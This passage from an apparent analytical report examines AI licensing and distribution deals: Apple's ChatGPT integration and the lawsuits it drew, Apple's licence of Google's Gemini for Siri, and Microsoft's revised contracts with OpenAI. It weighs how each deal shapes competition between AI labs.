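Poor results also do not show that OpenAI should have asked for cash. If few people used ChatGPT through Siri, Apple gained little from it too, and the bargaining formula still gives a payment close to zero. OpenAI lacked a way to make Apple promote the product. Its attempts to renegotiate stalled, and the public filings redact part of the discussion of talks in March 2026. By May, OpenAI's lawyers were working with an outside firm on options that included a formal notice of breach, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple-OpenAI Alliance Frays, Setting Up Possible Legal Fight* (2026). The New York Times,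 which Nusca quotes, suggested that the threat could serve as a bargaining chip while Apple prepared to work with other labs. The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Apple had promised any particular placement.

The experience may have changed which contracts OpenAI was willing to bid for. The Next Web's *OpenAI is preparing to sue Apple over a partnership* reports that Apple also considered OpenAI as the supplier of Siri's underlying model, but OpenAI declined because it felt Apple had treated it badly in the first deal. The contract went to Google. OpenAI would have some reason to say it declined even if it had lost the contract. If the report is right, one of the strongest labs dropped out of a competition for a billion-dollar customer because of how that customer had treated it.

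### xAI's lawsuit

xAI makes the chatbot Grok and now belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI. Together with X Corp., Musk's social media company, it filed a 61-page complaint in a Texas federal court in August 2025, as reported in PBS's *Elon Musk sues Apple and OpenAI alleging they are stifling AI competition*. The complaint accused Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to protect a monopoly each, Apple's in smartphones and OpenAI's in chatbots.

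xAI's argument about chatbots resembles the District Court's finding about Google's search contracts. A chatbot with more users collects more prompts, and training on them improves the model, which attracts still more users. xAI argued that Apple gave OpenAI prompts no rival could get by putting only ChatGPT into Siri. If this were true, the deal would raise the stakes for every lab, because the winner would gain both users and an advantage in the next round of development, while the losers would fall further behind. In Katz and Shapiro's model, the preemption incentive would be larger.

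The argument about smartphones is more speculative. Musk wants to turn X into a "super app" that combines messaging, payments, shopping and entertainment. People who did everything in such an app would care less which phone they used, and xAI claimed that Apple was helping OpenAI to prevent this. Apple replied that the theory depended on a long chain of guesses. Consumers would have to send their extra prompts to Grok rather than another chatbot, those prompts would have to make Grok much better, X would have to become more popular as a result, and phone makers would eventually have to respond by selling simpler phones.

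#### How many prompts were at stake

xAI estimated that the deal might give OpenAI "up to 55 percent" of the prompts that people send to chatbots. OpenAI worked out where the number apparently came from. Siri receives about 1.5 billion requests a day, people sent chatbots about 2.7 billion prompts a day in 2024, and 1.5 divided by 2.7 is roughly 55%.

This ratio is not a market share, because the 2.7 billion presumably did not include most of the Siri requests. Adding them gives Siri 1.5 out of 4.2 billion, or 36%. That assumes ChatGPT received every Siri request on every device, including requests to set a timer. ChatGPT actually received a request only if the phone was new enough, the user had opted in, and Siri passed the request on. To use invented figures, if a fifth of requests came from suitable phones, three in ten of those came from users who had opted in, and Siri passed on one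 in twenty of the remainder, ChatGPT would have received 4.5 million a day, or about 0.2% of the 2.7 billion. OpenAI could train only on the requests that came from linked accounts.

The true fractions are not public. But if use was even roughly as low as OpenAI says, the deal cannot have deprived Grok of much training data. In a February brief, OpenAI (2026) complained that xAI had not produced any internal documents on the merits of its case, including the claim about data. OpenAI also accused xAI of destroying evidence by using self-deleting messages. The brief relied on a sworn statement from xAI's former finance chief, who had since joined OpenAI.

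#### Non-exclusive on paper

Apple's main legal defence was that the contract left it free to work with other labs. xAI answered that Apple had turned many of them away and that ChatGPT was still the only chatbot built into the iPhone. In a November 2025 brief summarised by MLex (2025), Apple said that Musk's companies had not identified any court that accepted this theory of exclusive dealing. It said that every case they cited involved an agreement that required exclusivity, in its wording or in practice.

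Apple integrated no rival to ChatGPT for well over a year after the announcement, even though OpenAI had failed to get exclusivity into the contract. One practical reason Apple mentioned was that each integration takes substantial investment. A platform that is free to use several labs may therefore use just one for a long time, and a lab deciding how much to spend would do better to look at how the platform has behaved than at whether its contract is exclusive.

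Apple also told the court that it needed to be able to choose partners based on quality, privacy and safety. In a footnote, it said vetting was particularly important because of problems such as risks to children, sexual images made without consent, and "jailbreaking", or tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. OpenAI pointed to a July 2025 incident in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Apple had picked ChatGPT a year earlier, so the incident cannot explain that choice, although it could explain why Apple did not add Grok later. These are lawyers' arguments, and Apple may have had other motives. Still, if platforms turn away labs over safety failures, a lab that wants to reach their users has a commercial reason to avoid them.

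#### The settlement and what remains

Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case in November 2025 and gave no reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025), so his order is little evidence of how strong xAI's theory is. On September 14, 2026, Musk's companies settled with Apple, permanently dropping their claims against it on undisclosed terms, according to Katz's *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (2026).

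OpenAI, now the only defendant, asked to see the settlement because the terms might undermine the case against it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports that the court refused because it found the agreement irrelevant to the claims against OpenAI. OpenAI has asked the court to rule on the remaining claims before trial, in a request that includes the company's account of the failed integration, according to Mendes's *OpenAI says Apple Intelligence users showed little interest in ChatGPT integration* (2026).

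### OpenAI's devices and the trade-secret suits

In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy io, a hardware company founded by Jony Ive, the former Apple designer behind the look of the iPhone, for about $6.5 billion. OpenAI planned to build a new kind of AI device. This annoyed Apple's executives, according to TechRepublic's *Apple and OpenAI’s ChatGPT Deal Reportedly Risks Legal Clash*.

On July 10, 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, io and two former Apple employees. One of the two, Tang Tan, was a longtime Apple design executive and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple claimed the defendants had taken confidential information to "jumpstart" OpenAI's hardware work, according to Zimmermann's *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said Apple wanted to stop it from hiring engineers.

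At the end of August, OpenAI asked the court to reject Apple's request for an immediate ban on using the disputed information, and called the allegations a "witch hunt". The same day, Apple accused OpenAI of destroying evidence (Axios, *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here*, 2026). In October, OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues.

OpenAI countersued on November 27. It alleges that Apple got details of an unreleased device from an employee who left Apple for OpenAI and returned after six months, and that Apple pressured at least one shared supplier to stop working for OpenAI. Apple denies both allegations and calls the countersuit "a transparent attempt to distract" from its own case, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Trade Secrets* (2026). Neither side has proved its claims, and the case is not due in court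 until July 2027.

The allegation about suppliers matters most for the relationship between labs and platforms. A lab that can build its own device is less dependent on phone makers when it negotiates with them. If Apple can make factories wary of working with OpenAI, building a device becomes slower and more expensive, and Apple's control over access to its users becomes more valuable.

#### Did the disappointing deal push OpenAI into hardware?

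OpenAI lowered its forecast for the Siri integration in January 2025 and agreed to buy io four months later, so its lower expectations could have contributed to the purchase. A lab that finds it cannot rely on a platform to promote its product has an obvious reason to want one that doesn't depend on a platform.

But OpenAI was interested in devices before its poor start in Siri. In September 2023, nine months before the announcement with Apple, news outlets reported talks between Ive and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The poor start may have made OpenAI more willing to buy io. The device work could also have harmed the partnership, since Apple would have had less reason to promote a company preparing to compete with it. That cannot explain the slow first month, when OpenAI had not yet bought io, but it may help explain why the later talks made no progress.

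A successful deal might not have kept OpenAI out of hardware either. Google developed Android into the world's most widely used phone operating system while earning a fortune from its search deal with Apple. The more a company earns through another company's phone, the more it stands to lose if the phone's maker picks another supplier. OpenAI may simply believe an AI device will sell. The trade-secret case could eventually clarify its motives, because the companies may have to disclose how they recruited people and developed hardware.

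Competition in devices is not in itself a race for capability. OpenAI gained device designers by acquiring io, which does not directly make its models more capable. A lab with a popular device would also be under less pressure to have the best model when a phone maker chooses a supplier. But the dispute gives Apple a reason to depend less on OpenAI, and possibly on labs in general. If Apple responded by training frontier models itself, the labs would have another rival.

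### What the next lab should expect to gain

OpenAI's experience suggests that reaching a platform's users can be worth little if the platform controls how they find the product. This affects how hard labs race, because a lab will spend only what it expects the prize to be worth.

In the earlier invented example, four firms raced for a prize of $40 billion and spent $30 billion in total. When one of them withdrew and offered the best lab a licence worth $8 billion, the other three spent $32 billion. Now suppose the licence provides only access to users, worth $8 billion with good placement but $1 billion with poor placement. A lab that thinks the two equally likely would value the access at $4.5 billion. The prize would then be $44.5 billion and total spending $29.7 billion, slightly less than when all four firms raced. Doubt about placement would therefore be enough to make the deal slightly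 reduce spending on the race instead of increasing it.

This applies only once labs have learned to doubt the platform. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI expected billions from the deal in 2024, and its executives worried that Apple would quickly find another AI partner and OpenAI would lose the chance to reach Apple's users first. Any effect on the pace of OpenAI's work in those months would have come from what it expected then, however badly the deal turned out later.

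Labs can also protect themselves by asking for cash, which is worth the same wherever the platform puts the product, or by writing the placement into the contract, as Google did for Gemini on Samsung's phones. Google pays for that position, and OpenAI would probably have had to pay Apple for something similar. If the next lab gets such a guarantee, it can count on the full 8 again, minus what it pays, and has more reason to race for the deal than OpenAI's experience would suggest.

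## Apple and Google, 2025 to 2026: licensing Gemini for Siri

The ChatGPT agreement added another company's chatbot alongside Siri, but Siri itself still ran on Apple's own models, which were not good enough for the assistant Apple had promised. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next generation of those models would be based on Gemini. Apple is the clearest case of an abstaining licensee because it had the money to train a frontier model but instead compared models from three labs and licensed one.

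### How far Apple abstained

Apple has continued to build some models of its own. In 2023 it developed a framework for large language models and used it to make a chatbot for its employees, nicknamed Apple GPT, according to *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. From 2024 it released its own models, later called Apple Foundation Models, to run the AI features on its devices. But Apple bought far less computing capacity than its peers.

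Apple's capital spending, which covers buildings, servers and other equipment, was about $12.7 billion for a full fiscal year, according to *While big tech burns cash on AI, Apple waits* (Ioannou, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to spend about $92 billion in 2025, and Microsoft spent $34.9 billion in a single quarter (MacDailyNews, 2025). The gap widened at the turn of the year, when Apple was the only large technology company whose capital spending fell (Molla, *Apple is the only Big Tech company whose capex declined last quarter*), while Amazon forecast $200 billion for 2026.

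Apple had plenty of money. In the December 2025 quarter it made a net profit of $42.1 billion and spent $2.4 billion on property and equipment, according to Apple's *FY26 Q1 Consolidated Financial Statements*. It did not use the first months of the licence to catch up. Apple's *Q3 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026) shows that the book value of its property and equipment grew by only 3% in the nine months to June 2026.

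Apple spent more on AI than its capital spending suggests, because it also rented computing capacity, which does not count as capital spending. Kevan Parekh, Apple's finance chief, said in October 2025 that he did not see the company moving away from this "hybrid model" of owning and renting capacity. Apple later trained its 2026 models on rented chips designed by Google, but it was still a small customer for computing capacity compared with the frontier labs.

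Apple's abstention was also partly involuntary. In June 2024 it announced a Siri that could use personal information and act inside apps. A year later it said it had delayed the update because the system did not meet its quality standards, and in 2025 it dismissed the head of its AI work. A company that tries to build a good assistant and fails is a weak competitor at the frontier. In the contest models, the other firms face only slightly less pressure when such a firm exits, and Apple had no large training budget to withdraw.

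### The choice among three labs

By July 2025 Apple was testing models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as possible replacements for its own. Apple was first "going to rebuild Siri around Claude", Bloomberg's Mark Gurman said in an interview quoted in MacRumors' *New Siri* (2026). According to 9to5Mac, Apple put Anthropic and OpenAI first partly because the future of its search deal with Google was uncertain. In September 2025 a court ruled that Google could keep paying for default placement, and by early November Apple and Google were finalising the Siri agreement. This timing fits 9to5Mac's explanation but does not prove that the ruling changed Apple's mind.

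#### Anthropic's price

Gurman said that Anthropic was "holding them over a barrel" and wanted several billion dollars a year, with the price doubling annually. PYMNTS's *Apple Considered Anthropic and OpenAI Before Partnering With Google on AI* also reports several billion dollars a year over multiple years, but doesn't mention doubling. The two accounts are compatible, but both rely on Bloomberg's reporting, so they count as one source for the price. Neither includes Anthropic's side of the negotiations.

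The difference between the versions is large over a whole contract. If Anthropic had asked for $2 billion in the first year, an invented figure, three years would have cost $6 billion at a flat price and $14 billion with the price doubling each year. Google's reported fee of $1 billion a year adds up to $3 billion, much less than either.

Anthropic's high price may have been reasonable. Serving hundreds of millions of Siri users would take a lot of computing capacity, which Anthropic could otherwise use for business customers or for training. If that capacity was worth several billion dollars a year to Anthropic, it was right to forgo a $1 billion contract.

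#### OpenAI's refusal

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly walked away from Apple*, a person close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that the company made "a conscious decision ..." in autumn 2025 and was concentrating on its own devices. Bloomberg gave a similar explanation, that the two companies were becoming competitors. Either motive is compatible with OpenAI's reported resentment over the ChatGPT deal.

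The timing leaves some doubt about how much OpenAI gave up. Apple was close to signing with Google by November 5, so OpenAI may have turned down a contract it was already likely to lose. If OpenAI withdrew earlier, Apple had only two serious candidates by the end, and one was asking several times as much as the other.

#### Quality and privacy

Apple built several internal versions and tested them against its own quality benchmarks, according to Open Magazine's *Apple, Google and OpenAI*. The magazine lists four reported reasons Apple chose Gemini: it did better under sustained testing, Google trained a custom model for Apple, the model could run securely on Apple's servers, and Google offered scale and long-term infrastructure. Apple has not published the test results, so outsiders can't tell how large Gemini's advantage was.

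Open Magazine also mentions that Gemini 3 topped several benchmarks after its launch in November 2025, while GPT-5 had disappointed many users in August. Gemini 3 came out after Bloomberg reported that a deal was near, so its public success cannot have decided Apple's choice, though Apple may have tried an early version.

Privacy mattered because Apple does not let partners train on its users' data. Fortune (2026) reported one theory that Google, which owns its cloud, could offer guarantees on privacy and intellectual property that Anthropic and OpenAI could not match. But Gurman says Apple already runs custom versions of Claude on its own servers for its employees. Anthropic was evidently willing to let Apple host a model, so privacy alone probably did not rule Anthropic out. Running a model for more than a billion phones is a much bigger job, and Google's infrastructure would have been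 an advantage there.

#### The best model or the best offer

Apple seems to have chosen Gemini because Google made the best offer. It leaned towards Claude at first and dropped it at least partly over money. In their joint statement, Apple and Google said Google had "the most capable foundation", but both companies had reason to praise the product. Apple still seems to have required a minimum level of quality, since it passed over its own models, which needed no licence fee.

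Apple could do better with a weaker model if the fee was low enough. Suppose Claude would have been worth 5 a year to Apple for a fee of 3, and Gemini 4 for a fee of 1. Apple would gain 2 from Claude and 3 from Gemini, so it would choose Gemini, the weaker model. At a fee of 3, Claude would have had to be worth more than 6 for Apple to choose it.

A lab that wants a contract like Apple's can therefore gain as much from making its model cheaper to run as from making it more capable. This weakens the argument that licences push labs to race for capability, because labs would put some of their effort into efficiency. The reported reasons for Apple's choice do not include the suppliers' safety testing. Apple does its own safety training and testing on the finished models, which may be why a supplier's safety record mattered less.

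### The terms

The two-paragraph joint statement that Google (2026) published on January 12 describes a "multi-year collaboration" in which Apple's next models will be based on Gemini and on Google's cloud technology. It does not give the price, the exact duration of the deal or the size of the models.

Apple would pay Google about $1 billion a year, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025), which cites people with knowledge of the talks. They also said the model has 1.2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. According to 9to5Mac, the Financial Times reported that the deal is a cloud-computing contract that could bring Google several billion dollars over time. That is consistent with a fee of about $1 billion a year over several years. Cloud contracts often charge by use, so the payments could also grow if people use Siri more.

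$1 billion a year is about 67 cents for each of the roughly 1.5 billion iPhone users that Fortune mentions. Many of them have phones too old for the new features, so the fee per actual user is higher, but it is still small for a phone maker.

#### Branding and data

The deal is a white-label licence, so Apple presents the model under its own brand, in a new assistant called Siri AI. Siri AI and Google's Gemini assistant are separate products that draw on the same family of models. "The amount of Google Assistant we use is none," said Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, as quoted in MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Lovejoy (2026), in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*, attributes part of the confusion to Google, which uses the name Gemini both for its models and for the assistant on Android phones.

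Google also gets no data from Siri's users, if Apple's description is accurate. Apple says its servers never store requests or share them with anyone. In the lawsuit over ChatGPT, xAI argued that a lab that wins a place in Siri receives user prompts that improve its next model. Google's licence does not give it those prompts, so losing this contract does not leave a lab further behind in training data.

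#### Exclusivity

The agreement is reportedly not exclusive, and Apple uses other suppliers. Apple told reporters that the Google deal would not affect the ChatGPT integration. It also uses Claude for much of its internal work and, according to AppleInsider, will need a different model for Siri in China. But Google supplies the foundation for Siri itself, and a platform normally has only one supplier in that role at a time.

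#### The right to distil

In March 2026 The Information reported that Apple has "complete access" to Gemini in its own data centres and can use it to produce smaller models. The companies did not announce this term, which may be the most valuable in the deal. The report relies on one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the arrangement.

The Decoder explains that Apple records Gemini's reasoning and answers, then trains a smaller model to imitate both. The smaller model needs far less computing power and can run on a phone without an internet connection. The Decoder adds that Chinese companies have allegedly done this secretly with American models, whereas Apple pays to do it.

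Apple can both run Gemini and use it to train models of its own, which makes the fee look even lower. The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Apple may keep the models it distills from Gemini if the deal ends. Even if it may, those models would reflect what Gemini could do when they were trained. To keep up with the next generation, Apple would need to distill from a newer model or train a frontier model itself.

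### What Apple built from Gemini

In June 2026 Apple presented five models, which it says it custom-built "in collaboration with Google". Two run on its devices and three on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing requests on servers without keeping users' data.

| Model | Hardware | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Apple devices | Everyday tasks, with 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Apple's most capable devices | Speech, dictation and images, with 20 billion parameters |
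| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple chips | Most requests that need a server |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple chips | Making and editing pictures |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Complex reasoning and multi-step tasks |

The last row marks a change in Apple's policy. Private Cloud Compute used to run only in Apple's data centres on Apple's own chips (9to5Mac, 2026). Apple says the same privacy guarantees apply in Google's cloud, but Apple's most capable model now depends on Google for both hardware and technology, so switching suppliers would mean replacing both.

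#### How much is Google's

Sources differ on where the models came from. The joint statement said they would be "based on" Gemini, but Apple's technical account in June does not name Gemini. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, also from DeepLearning.AI, says Apple distilled all five from unspecified Gemini models. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* describes the cloud models as Apple's own, trained on proprietary data and then "refined" with data from Google's frontier models. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) says Siri runs on a custom Gemini model.

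Apple says it specialised all five models from a common foundation, but it does not say who trained that foundation. The public descriptions fit two possibilities. Apple may have trained it using Gemini as a teacher, in which case Apple has the staff and methods to continue with a different teacher. Or the foundation may be a version of Gemini, in which case replacing Google would mean starting again.

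Apple clearly did part of the work itself, and its researchers developed the technique that AFM 3 Core Advanced uses to run on a phone. The model is too big for a phone's working memory, so Apple keeps it in flash storage, which is larger but slower. A small part of the model selects the sections likely to be useful for each request, and the phone loads only those, between 1 and 4 billion parameters at a time. Other models of this type select new sections for every token, but flash storage is too slow for that, so Apple's model selects them once per request and updates the selection occasionally. Apple has thus kept doing research that helps sell phones, while leaving the expensive work on general capability to a lab.

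#### How much better the models are

Apple had human graders compare its new models with those of 2025. The graders preferred the new server model on 64.7% of prompts and the old one on 8.7%, with no preference on the rest. For the small model that runs on phones, the figures were 45.6% and 23.3%. AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which runs in Google's cloud, raised overall satisfaction with text answers by roughly another 10% over AFM 3 Cloud.

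These are large improvements, but the graders worked for Apple and compared the models only with Apple's earlier ones, so the results do not show how close Siri is to ChatGPT or Claude. They also do not show how much of the improvement came from Gemini, because Apple greatly increased its own training at the same time.

### A slow release

Licensing was supposed to be quick, but users may wait nearly three years from Apple's first announcement to the final version of Siri AI. In January 2026, the plan was to deliver a first update in the spring and a full chatbot version with iOS 27, the next iPhone operating system. Apple presented Siri AI in June and opened a public beta in July. In November, mobiFlip's *Siri AI* (2026) still gave spring 2027 as the expected release date for the final version, which will probably reach Germany then too.

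Other parts are on a similar schedule. Since early November, developers have been able to test ways for Siri to carry out actions in their apps, but they cannot submit the results to the App Store until spring, according to Levytam (2026), in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*. Better control of Apple's own apps is also due in spring, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026).

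The delay affects what labs compete for. Apple chose its supplier in late 2025, and by spring 2027 the labs will have released several successors to the models it tested. A small lead in those tests would have mattered little by then. Apple was buying access to a series of future models, so a lab's record, capacity and likely progress should have counted for more than its position that month. Labs competing for a contract awarded this way have less reason to rush a particular release.

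Apple shows little sign of planning to replace Gemini. Gurman, quoted by Reece (2026), reported in November 2026 that Federighi's boss, John Ternus, was frustrated by a lack of urgency and had pushed Federighi to speed up the company's AI plans. Reece expects the Gemini licence to help, since Siri can improve along with Google's models. Apple has also laid off people who worked on Siri's older infrastructure while sparing its newer AI systems, according to MacRumors' *Gurman* (2026). These reports suggest that Apple is committing further to the new Siri. Ternus's impatience could one day lead Apple to start its own frontier programme, but so far it has led to pressure for faster products.

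### Opening Siri to other chatbots

While Google supplies the model behind Siri, Apple has been preparing to let users send requests to other chatbots. MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (March 2026) described a plan called Extensions. AI companies would add support for it to their apps, and users who had installed one of those apps could send it requests through Siri. Apple would earn more from subscriptions bought through the App Store, and ChatGPT would no longer be the only outside chatbot in Siri. Bloomberg's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features* (May 2026) reported that users would also be able to choose outside models for writing and for making images.

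Apple did not announce Extensions at its June event, according to Tom's Guide's *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*. The Siri app it showed there starts with Siri but lets users quickly switch to ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). In September, somebody found unannounced code that lets Claude appear in Siri the same way ChatGPT does. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) says the design allows for outside models at a surprisingly deep level. The code is evidence that Apple is preparing the feature, but Apple could still leave it switched off.

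If Apple goes ahead, Extensions would help the other labs only modestly. ChatGPT has been an option in Siri since 2024, but few people use it there, and Extensions would mostly serve people who already prefer another chatbot. A design that lets Apple change the model behind a feature without rebuilding the feature would matter more for the race, because Google would have to keep competing for its position and a lab that lost in 2025 would have a reason to keep trying.

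### Did Apple get a bargain or give away power?

Gruber (2025) called $1 billion a year "such a steal" that he wondered why Google had agreed to it. DeepLearning.AI's summary credits Apple's skill in playing the three labs against each other. On this reading, frontier models are becoming interchangeable, and a company that has customers can wait for the labs to pay for development, then license a model cheaply.

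The reported bids only partly support that. If rivalry had set the price, Google could have raised its price until Apple preferred the next-best offer. Anthropic was asking several times as much and OpenAI reportedly did not want the job, so Google could apparently have asked for more and still won. It may not have known this during the talks. Apple could also have threatened to wait another year, since it had already waited two.

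Besides earning the fee, Google may have wanted to keep OpenAI and Anthropic out of Apple's products, as Gruber suggests. That motive would lower the price. In the earlier invented example of a model under the platform's brand, the platform paid 1.5. If the deal also spares the lab a loss of 1, because a rival would otherwise get the contract, the two sides split that extra gain evenly and the platform pays only 1. A low fee is therefore poor evidence that models have become cheap, since it can also mean that the lab puts a high value on being the supplier.

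Olson (2026), in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google*, argues instead that Apple risks relying too much on a competitor and giving it leverage. Joux (2026), in *Apple s’associe à Alphabet pour intégrer Gemini aux iPhone*, also calls the deal a risky bet, because Gemini is now on all smartphones, both Android and iPhone. Google could raise the price at renewal or keep its newest features for Android. Apple also depends on Google's search payments, so it would have a lot to lose in a dispute.

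Apple has some protection because it can distil Gemini, use other suppliers and perhaps replace the model behind Siri. Google also has reason to avoid a quarrel, since Apple decides which search engine iPhone users see first. Apple is probably most exposed with AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which it cannot easily move out of Google's cloud.

How much the deal strengthens Google is less clear. The fee is about 0.25% of Google's revenue, which passed $100 billion in a single quarter of 2025. More importantly, Apple keeps the users. Being the default search engine in Safari is valuable to Google because people get used to Google, but people who talk to Siri AI get used to Siri. Apple could switch suppliers when the contract ends, and many users would not notice, so Google's gain lasts only as long as the contract.

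### What the deal means for the labs that lost

If Apple simply got a low price, other labs have learned that a very large customer may pay very little. The contest formula implies that three equal labs competing for a fee of $1 billion a year over three years would together spend at most $2 billion extra to win it. Subtracting the cost of serving Apple's users would make the prize smaller. A fee of this size cannot noticeably speed up the race, since $2 billion is only 1% of what Amazon alone expects to invest in 2026.

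On the second reading, the deal is more threatening to rivals, because an iPhone owner with a capable Siri may not need a separate chatbot. Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*, wrote after a month with the test version that the new Siri would pose a serious threat to OpenAI. Fortune judged in January that the deal was good for Google and bad for OpenAI. If they are right, a lab that loses such a contract to a rival loses some of its own users as well as the fee. In Katz and Shapiro's terms, the loss of users adds to the preemption incentive. Viticci's view was a reviewer's forecast, made before most iPhone owners could use the product.

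OpenAI has responded by working on its own distribution channel. It bought the device company io before Apple chose Google, so the Gemini licence cannot have caused the purchase, but each capable assistant that a phone maker builds in gives OpenAI another reason to continue.

Anthropic lost the contract for Siri but kept Apple as a customer. "Apple runs on Anthropic at this point," Gurman said, referring to product development and many internal tools. Anthropic earns most of its money from coding and similar work for businesses. Apple in effect uses Google's model for consumers and Anthropic's for employees. A lab that can lose the consumer contract and still sell to the same company has less reason to cut corners to win that contract.

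## Microsoft, 2019 to 2026: from exclusive licensee to builder of its own models

Microsoft started with a licence, whereas Apple turned to one after its own work on Siri had disappointed. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, then a small research lab, in 2019, and accepted a contract that came to bar it from doing its own frontier research. That restriction ended in October 2025. By June 2026, Microsoft had released seven models and said that it wanted to stop paying one of its suppliers.

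### The exclusive licence and its limits

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described the deal when he testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft also provided custom-built supercomputers and cloud computing, Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported. In return it got OpenAI's know-how, an exclusive licence to turn OpenAI's technology into products, and income from cloud fees, a profit share and its equity. OpenAI could still sell its own technology, so the licence excluded only other platforms. Microsoft also gained the right to place 20 of its employees at OpenAI.

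According to GeekWire, Nadella called the decision to back OpenAI a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing capacity from its own AI teams. In the simple contest model, a firm that withdraws from the race stops spending on it. Microsoft instead gave its computing capacity to OpenAI, which was still competing, so total effort may not have fallen at all even though there was one fewer firm at the frontier.

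In an April 2022 email, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let the young Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft ended up with the stronger business.

The contract also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and from training any model that needed more than a set amount of computing power (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the bar on AGI ran until 2030 (as cited in The Decoder, *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*). Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI unit, called the size limit "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. In Gallini's model, a leader deters a rival's research by offering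 a generous licence, whereas OpenAI's contract explicitly prohibited some of it.

Microsoft could also lose the licence early. Under a 2019 clause, OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access to its technology if OpenAI's board decided that the lab had achieved AGI, which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A 2023 addition covered an AI capable of earning the maximum profits due to investors, which for Microsoft then meant $92 billion. The AI did not have to earn the money, but Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation. The clauses gave OpenAI another reason to move quickly, since reaching AGI would let it cut off its largest licensee. They also gave Microsoft a reason to prepare for losing access.

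### Two revisions in six months

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm and needed Microsoft's approval. According to The Decoder, Microsoft withheld its approval and used the veto to negotiate. The companies reached a new agreement in October 2025 and amended it in April 2026.

| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, until AGI or 2030 | Exclusive until AGI, with rights to models through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
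| Microsoft's own AGI research | Barred | Allowed, with size limits if it uses OpenAI's technology | Allowed |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of its Azure sales of OpenAI models | Unchanged | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue | Continue until a panel verifies AGI | Same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |

Under the October agreement, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Microsoft's licence also stopped covering OpenAI's consumer hardware, a few months after OpenAI agreed to buy io.

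The size limits in the table applied only if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI, and they were far larger than the systems used to train the leading models at the time. Models that Microsoft built without that technology had no such limit. Microsoft therefore had a contractual reason, as well as any technical ones, to train its next models from scratch.

The April amendment loosened the relationship further. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, according to OpenAI (2026). Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, which had been 20%, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, but The Information reported a cap of $38 billion, according to GeekWire. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach that cap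 after $190 billion of revenue. The payments are now independent of OpenAI's technological progress, so declaring AGI would no longer end them, which removes one small incentive for OpenAI to reach AGI early.

Microsoft's loss of exclusivity probably puts more pressure on OpenAI to have the best model. It followed a dispute over OpenAI's $50 billion deal with Amazon, which Microsoft had considered challenging in court, according to CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share*. David Berry, an analyst quoted in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026), thinks Microsoft can now choose among the best models, while OpenAI "has to be the best of the best to attract cloud providers". An exclusive distributor had given OpenAI a market even when another lab was slightly ahead. OpenAI can now reach more customers, but it has to win each distributor's support.

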